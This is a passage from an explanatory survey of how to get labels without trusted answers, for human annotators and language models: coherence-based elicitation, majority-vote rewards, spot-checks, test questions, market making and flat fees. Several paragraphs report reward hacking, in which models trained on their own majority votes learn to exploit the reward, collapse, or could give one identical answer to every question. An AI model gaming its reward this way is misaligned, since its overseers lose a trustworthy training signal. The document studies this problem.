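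Labeling every claim "true" would also make each label easy to predict, much like annotators always saying no. When Wen and colleagues removed the rule against contradictions, the search almost always ended this way on Alpaca, a set of comparisons between two replies. The rule prevents this by requiring opposite claims to have opposite labels. Reversing every label would also satisfy the rule, so only the model's prior understanding of words such as "harmless" favors the correct labels over the reversed ones.

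The labels worked nearly as well for training as correct labels. Models trained on them reached 77.0% accuracy at checking mathematical solutions and 90.9% at spotting common misconceptions, compared with 78.1% and 92.0% for models trained on correct labels. On Alpaca they reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on human annotators' labels.

Wen and colleagues also used the method to have a pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 comparisons by which output was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on Anthropic's human labels. On average the two scored about the same, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

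The method can only bring out concepts that the model already associates with the request. To show this, the researchers invented a person who likes poems about the sun. In each pair of poems, the one containing the word "sun" counted as better, but they told the model only to pick the better poem, and it did no better than guessing. Similarly, if a religious community has its own idea of blasphemy, the model applies the usual one unless the request spells out the community's standard.

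Later work makes the method look less special and less stable. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that showing a model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correctly labeled ones. Feeding the model's own predictions back as examples and removing contradictions closed 83% to 100%. With about 30,000 training items instead of 2,000, gold labels improved accuracy by about 10 more points, while the unsupervised methods they tested gained less, gained nothing or collapsed. When they ran the original method on Alpaca, label accuracy reached about 75% and then fell to about 46%, worse than a coin flip, and a company without gold labels wouldn't know when to stop.

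### Rewarding the most common answer

*SeRL* (2025) describes a simpler reward that needs only one model and no predictions. It is a form of output agreement in which the model answers the same question several times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such training pushes the model toward always giving its most likely answer, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model gives one answer 40% of the time and two others 35% and 25% of the time, and each round of training doubles the odds of the most common answer. That answer's share rises to 57% after one round, 73% after two and 96% after five. If a model calls curt replies rude 40% of the time and plain replies rude 5% of the time, training on this reward teaches it to call nothing rude. Annotators paid for matching also learn to do this.

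Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that long training on rewards derived from a model's own outputs can lead the model to exploit the reward while its performance collapses. In principle, the model could even come to give the same answer to every question. If it always answered 0, its answers would always match each other and earn the full reward.

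Collapse can be less obvious. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, using rewards based on either majority votes or the true answers. The model's answers became consistent much faster with majority votes, but the extra consistency did not make them more accurate. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that models commonly improve at first and then collapse as they learn to exploit their own votes. It covers safeguards such as discarding uncertain votes or stepping in when correct answers start to disappear, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

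Majority votes can still be useful when a model already knows the subject. Rahman and colleagues found that models with suitable earlier training could improve under rewards derived from their own outputs, while others mostly memorized. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) looks for the explanation in whole batches of questions, where the effect of wrong votes depends on whether their errors have something in common. Unrelated arithmetic mistakes may largely cancel out, but a shared preference for flattering or long answers would not, because it pushes the model the same way on every question.

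Rewarding mutual information removes the incentive to always answer 0, but it would still reward models, as it would annotators, for judging every reply by its length.

### What counted as a right answer

Nearly all of these experiments hid a right answer from the models and used it afterward to measure accuracy. The closest test on values is *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, in which Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied Internal Coherence Maximization to moral judgments. On a sample of everyday questions, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, the method matched crowd workers' labels at least 81% of the time with each of four models. On judgments about whether an act was clearly wrong, one model improved from 67% to 96%. The method did worst on questions about which of two experiences is more pleasant, where the same model reached 60%.

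| Work | What the models judged | What the researchers compared it with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qiu and colleagues | Questions in 85 fields | Known right answers |
| Chen, Zhu and colleagues | Exam questions | Known right answers |
| Wen and colleagues | Mathematics and misconceptions | Known right answers |
| Wen and colleagues | Which reply is more helpful and harmless | The majority of four people |
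| Wen and colleagues | Replies by the trained assistants | Scores from another Anthropic reward model |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Moral judgments | Crowd workers' labels |

When a question has a right answer, models that each have some information about it tend to agree, so a score based on agreement can reflect that information. On moral questions, models may agree because they were trained on the same conventional opinions. One of the two sets of moral judgments also excludes ambiguous items, often by requiring four out of five people to agree. High accuracy on the remaining items shows that a model can reproduce widely shared judgments, but not that it can represent a dispute.

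Peer prediction scores were much less reliable outside the sciences, even on questions with right answers. Qiu and colleagues found that the correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suspect that models' priors differ less in scientific fields.

Training a model to match its own majority answer on a disputed question would erase the disagreement that good labels would record. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods for drawing out a model's knowledge without reliable labels and found that they were often overconfident on questions about what should be done.

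## Is it better to check a few answers carefully, or to pay a flat fee?

A company that distrusts peer-based payments has two simpler options. It can spot-check, which means having a trusted reviewer judge a small random share of the answers and basing pay on those reviews. Or it can pay everyone the same and rely on their honesty. Lehmann advises against peer-based payments whenever the payer can find out the truth, because people then don't need to guess what others will report. For a value judgment, the trusted reviewer's verdict is the nearest thing to the truth.

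### What a rare check costs

As with the replicated experiments described earlier, checks can be rare if the payer raises the payment for each one to match. How large the bonus must be depends on how well an annotator's answer predicts the reviewer's. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, worked this out for students who grade each other's assignments, with teaching assistants as reviewers. A student earns a bonus if a check takes place and the two grades match. Applied to the rude-reply example, their formula for the lowest sufficient check rate is

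check rate = (cost of effort / bonus) / [P(both say yes) − P(only the annotator says yes)]

The term in brackets compares reading the reply with always saying no. Reading gains a match when both people say yes and loses one when only the annotator says yes.

Suppose the reviewer is sincere but reacts like anyone else. The reviewer and the annotator both say yes to 8% of replies, and the annotator alone says yes to 14%. The bracket is then negative, so no bonus is large enough to make honest answers the better choice. An annotator who always says no matches the reviewer 77.5% of the time, while an honest one matches only 71% of the time. Output agreement failed for the same reason, and the problem remains even when the reviewer is honest.

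Unchecked answers earn nothing, so checking yes answers more often than no answers makes a yes answer worth more. The table shows the check rates that make honest reading worth the effort, if that effort is valued at 10 cents.

| Bonus for a match | No answers checked | Yes answers checked | All answers checked | Average pay per reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | 15% | 51% | 23% | $0.67 |
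| $10 | 7% | 25% | 11% | $0.67 |
| $100 | 0.7% | 2.5% | 1.1% | $0.67 |

The check rates for the two answers have the same ratio as the peer truth serum's payments for them. Zarkoob and colleagues prove that letting the check rate depend on a person's own answer requires the least reviewing of any scheme they consider. The company must sometimes ignore a verdict it already has. If two annotators disagree about a reply and the company reviews it because of the yes, it can't automatically use the verdict to check the no as well, because that would increase the total reviewing needed.

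Rarer checks make an annotator's pay less predictable but don't change the average. If the bonus is $100, an honest annotator wins it about once in 150 replies. Heavy fines for bad answers would also make rare checks effective, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spot Check Equivalence* that most employers can't pay a negative amount.

This kind of spot check is peer prediction with a colleague the company knows is honest. Annotators' pay no longer depends on one another's reports, so they gain nothing by coordinating.

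### When peer prediction adds to the checking

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) showed in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that when a company has a trusted reviewer check some answers, using peer prediction for the rest can increase the number of checks it needs.

They first consider payments that depend only on reports and don't require knowing how often people react in each way. Such a payment can't distinguish careful reading from an easier signal, such as tone. If judgments of tone had the same statistical pattern as careful judgments of rudeness, both would earn the same. Judging tone would take no effort, so every annotator would be better off doing that. So for any payment of this type, there are situations in which everyone prefers a dishonest equilibrium to the honest one.

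They then compare two ways of paying for unchecked answers. Suppose annotators earn $5 per point under Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula, which rewards an annotator for agreeing with a colleague on the same reply and subtracts their agreement on different replies. When a reviewer checks an answer, the reviewer's answer replaces the colleague's in the formula. Half of all replies begin with a letter from A to M, and a reply's first letter is unrelated to whether it is curt.

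If unchecked answers earn a fixed fee, an annotator who reads the reply gains an average of 31 cents when the company checks it, and spends 10 cents' worth of effort whether or not it does. Checking 33% of replies is therefore enough to make reading worthwhile. If unchecked answers earn peer-based pay instead, honest annotators make 31 cents on every reply, or 21 cents after effort. Annotators who all answer by the first letter make nothing on checked replies but $2.50 on each of the rest, so honesty pays better only if the company checks at least 92% of replies.

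Gao and colleagues prove that, under conditions they consider natural, the same ordering holds for every peer-based payment of this type that they knew of. They add that a grading system with checks and a fixed reward worked well over three years in a large university class.

The proof assumes the company wants honesty to be the best-paid equilibrium. If the company only needs honesty to be an equilibrium, Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment needs no checks in this example. The proof also assumes that everyone sees the same cue without effort, and that using it would pay better than honesty even if reading took no effort. Xu and colleagues object that this assumption makes peer prediction worthless from the start.

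They also object that the proof holds the payments fixed. If the company with the fixed fee paid $50 per point for checked answers, it would need to check only 3.3% of replies, so the amount of checking it needs depends largely on its budget. Gao and colleagues set the budget aside because they had grades and online badges in mind.

Without a shared cue, peer-based payments look much better. Xu and colleagues simulated 50 workers who each labeled 50 items with one of four answers, and paid them by how many others they outscored. At a moderately high level of effort, a company would have to check just under 50% of items to motivate workers as well as Correlated Agreement did, and over 60% to match output agreement. The share was much lower when workers made little effort, because their colleagues' reports were then mostly noise. But the simulated workers always reported honestly, and the items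 had right answers.

Xu and colleagues concede that easily judged cues are a real danger in training language models. It is much easier to judge whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true.

A company can also combine the two methods by treating some annotators differently from others. Gao and colleagues describe a design by de Alfaro and others that arranges annotators in layers. Trusted reviewers check the top layer, and each lower layer is paid by peer prediction against the layer above. The top layer does best by being honest, so the next layer does too, and so on. The theorem doesn't rule out this design, but all the annotators have to know which layer they are in.

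### Choosing test questions

Companies usually check annotators by mixing in comparisons that already have a gold label, so nobody has to review new answers. The 2025 analysis *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* gives two rules for choosing these comparisons. Their gold labels should be nearly certain, or a careful annotator may fail the check. They should also look like the other comparisons, or annotators will save their effort for the tests.

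The proposed method uses an existing reward model to find suitable comparisons. If the model gives one answer a probability p of being preferred, its certainty is

certainty = 2 × |p − 1/2|

The company picks the comparisons where the reward model's certainty is highest, and experts can then review them. On most of the six preference datasets tested, the model agreed with the recorded choice in over 90% of the tenth of comparisons with the highest certainty.

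The analysis recommends a few dozen to a hundred test questions, but shows that adding more has limited value. More questions measure care more precisely, which lets annotators reduce their effort until they are just above the pass mark. As the number of questions n grows, an annotator's chance of failing therefore shrinks only about as fast as 1/√(n log n), instead of exponentially. Going from 25 to 100 questions cuts it by a little more than half.

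In the paper's trial, described earlier, each of the 90 annotators judged nine comparisons, two of which were tests. Among those whose tests were real comparisons, people who passed got 92.2% of the other seven right, and people who failed got 81.1%. Among those whose tests were instructions to choose a particular answer, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. With so few people and questions, the difference between the two kinds of test could be due to chance. Everyone could earn the same bonus, so the trial doesn't show whether test questions make people more careful.

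The other seven comparisons also had fairly clear answers. A disputed comparison can't serve as a test question, because a wrong answer may mean either that the annotator was careless or that they have different values. Test questions can therefore show that annotators are paying attention, but not that they are sincere on disputed comparisons, where sincerity matters most.

### What can a reviewer's verdict be?

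For disputed questions, the company has to decide what counts as a check, and one option is a panel's majority verdict. In the rude-reply example, 60% of people don't find even curt replies rude, so a large panel would judge nearly every reply not rude. Annotators who always answered "not rude" would nearly always match the panel, while honest annotators would match it only 77.5% of the time. If the panel reported percentages instead, the company could pay annotators for forecasting them accurately, but still not for their own opinions.

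Another option is a slow, deliberated verdict, from someone who spends an hour on the conversation and hears from people whom such replies affect. Suppose this reviewer always concludes that curt replies are rude and plain ones aren't. Honest annotators match the verdict 67.5% of the time, while always giving the same answer matches 50% of the time. To cover 10 cents' worth of effort, the bonus for a match must be

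bonus = $0.10 / (check rate × 0.175)

This comes to $5.71 if the company checks one answer in ten and $57 if it checks one in a hundred. But annotators who can recognize a curt reply now earn more by calling it rude, even if it doesn't bother them. The check rewards them for predicting the reviewer's verdict, which is fine if the company wants them to extend that reviewer's judgment to more cases. If it wants their own values, it has the same problem as before, because an annotator who prefers gentle answers loses money by saying so when the reviewer prefers frank ones, just as they would if their colleagues preferred frank ones.

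Asking the same person again avoids penalizing unusual views, since people who hold them can still agree with themselves. Suppose an annotator has firm preferences but flips a coin on a random 40% of comparisons. If the company repeats a comparison later with the answers in a new order, the two choices will match 68% of the time, compared with 100% for someone who always reads carefully. However, someone who always picks the longer answer will also match 100% of the time. If pay depended on matching, people who sincerely change their minds would lose money, and people with no settled view would have a reason to adopt a simple rule and stick to it.

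### Forecasting what a reviewer would conclude

If deliberation is too expensive to use on every question, people can bet on its result. A company could open a prediction market on each of a thousand disputed replies, have a panel deliberate on ten chosen at random, and cancel the bets on the rest. Unlike the self-resolving markets described earlier, these would settle on an outside result, the panel's conclusion.

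The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a version for language models in *AI safety via market making* (2020). One model, the market maker, predicts the verdict a human reviewer will give on a question after reading the arguments. A second model, the trader, writes an argument meant to change that prediction as much as possible. The market maker reads it and predicts again, and the two repeat this until the predictions stop changing. The reviewer then reads the arguments and gives a verdict. Training rewards the market maker for predictions close to the verdict and the trader for changing the predictions.

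Suppose the question is whether a joke about a religion is acceptable, and the market maker first predicts a 70% chance that the reviewer will say yes. The trader points out that the joke repeats an old slander, and the prediction falls to 40%. The trader then points out that the comedian belongs to that religion, and the prediction rises to 55%. If no further argument moves it, a well-trained market maker should start near 55% on similar questions. After training, the company keeps only the market maker.

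The trader must care only about the next change in the prediction, because otherwise it could earn more by releasing its information in small pieces. Hubinger acknowledges that false arguments may convince the reviewer more than true ones. He suggests letting the trader question earlier versions of itself to expose lies, which could help with a false claim about the comedian. This questioning helps less when an argument is accurate but manipulative, because there may be no fact that refutes it. And if some new argument can always change the reviewer's mind, the trader has no settled verdict to forecast.

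Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version with 16 language models. Each model played both roles for up to ten rounds without being trained for either, and the researchers compared its first and last answers. Average accuracy on everyday ethical dilemmas rose by about 6 points for the Qwen family and by about 1 point for the GPT and Llama families. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test.

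This trial had no human reviewer, and even the ethical questions had an answer key. It therefore tested whether models improve their answers by arguing with themselves, not whether they can predict what a person would conclude after careful thought.

### The case for a flat fee

A flat fee gives annotators no financial reason to lie, which may be enough to keep them honest. In *Preferences for Truth-telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined data from 90 experiments in which people could earn more by misreporting private information, and found that people lied surprisingly little. The researchers then ran new experiments to compare possible explanations, and concluded that people tell the truth mainly because they want to be honest and to be seen as honest.

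Peer-based payments can work against these motives. Under output agreement at $1 per match, an annotator who finds a reply rude gives up 28 cents by saying so. Under a flat fee, annotators lose no money by being honest, even if their views are unusual. In the candy game, two thirds of players on flat pay were honest throughout, a far larger share than under most peer-based rules.

People can also misunderstand a payment that rewards honesty. In *Belief Elicitation* (2020), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested a scoring rule that pays in chances to win a prize, like the lottery that Miller and colleagues suggested. When they clearly explained the incentives, more than 40% of reports were false, and only 15% of participants were truthful throughout. Participants were most truthful when the researchers withheld the numbers behind the incentives. The published version, *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral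 Incentive Compatibility* (2022), adds that when people chose directly among the possible payments, most didn't pick the one that is best for them in theory.

The false reports tended toward the middle of the scale, a pattern that a later *Replication Report* confirmed using the original data. A quadratic score shows why this is tempting. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can report 60% instead. If the event doesn't happen, their chance of winning rises from 51% to 64%. If it does, their chance falls only from 91% to 84%. The false report seems to protect them against a bad outcome, and it lowers their average chance of winning by just one percentage point.

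This rule is simpler than most peer-based payments because it doesn't depend on other people. Lehmann concludes that peer-based payments can't yet be recommended for practical use, mainly because respondents don't understand how their reports affect their rewards. He also describes a 2011 study in which people rated the quality of content more accurately when they were told that honesty would pay than when a proper scoring rule determined their pay.

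The main objection to a flat fee is that it doesn't get annotators to put in effort. People in the honesty experiments already had private information to report, but an annotator has to read two long answers before forming a judgment. Someone who skims them and sincerely prefers the more confident one is being honest, but hasn't read carefully. Peer betting got more people to do a tedious task than a flat fee did.

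Adding test questions to a flat fee gives annotators some reason to read, without paying them to conform on disputed comparisons. But the tests are easy by design, and an annotator who can pass them by skimming has no financial reason to read the close comparisons more carefully. Wu's experiment with reversed labels showed that these close comparisons matter a great deal in training a reward model.
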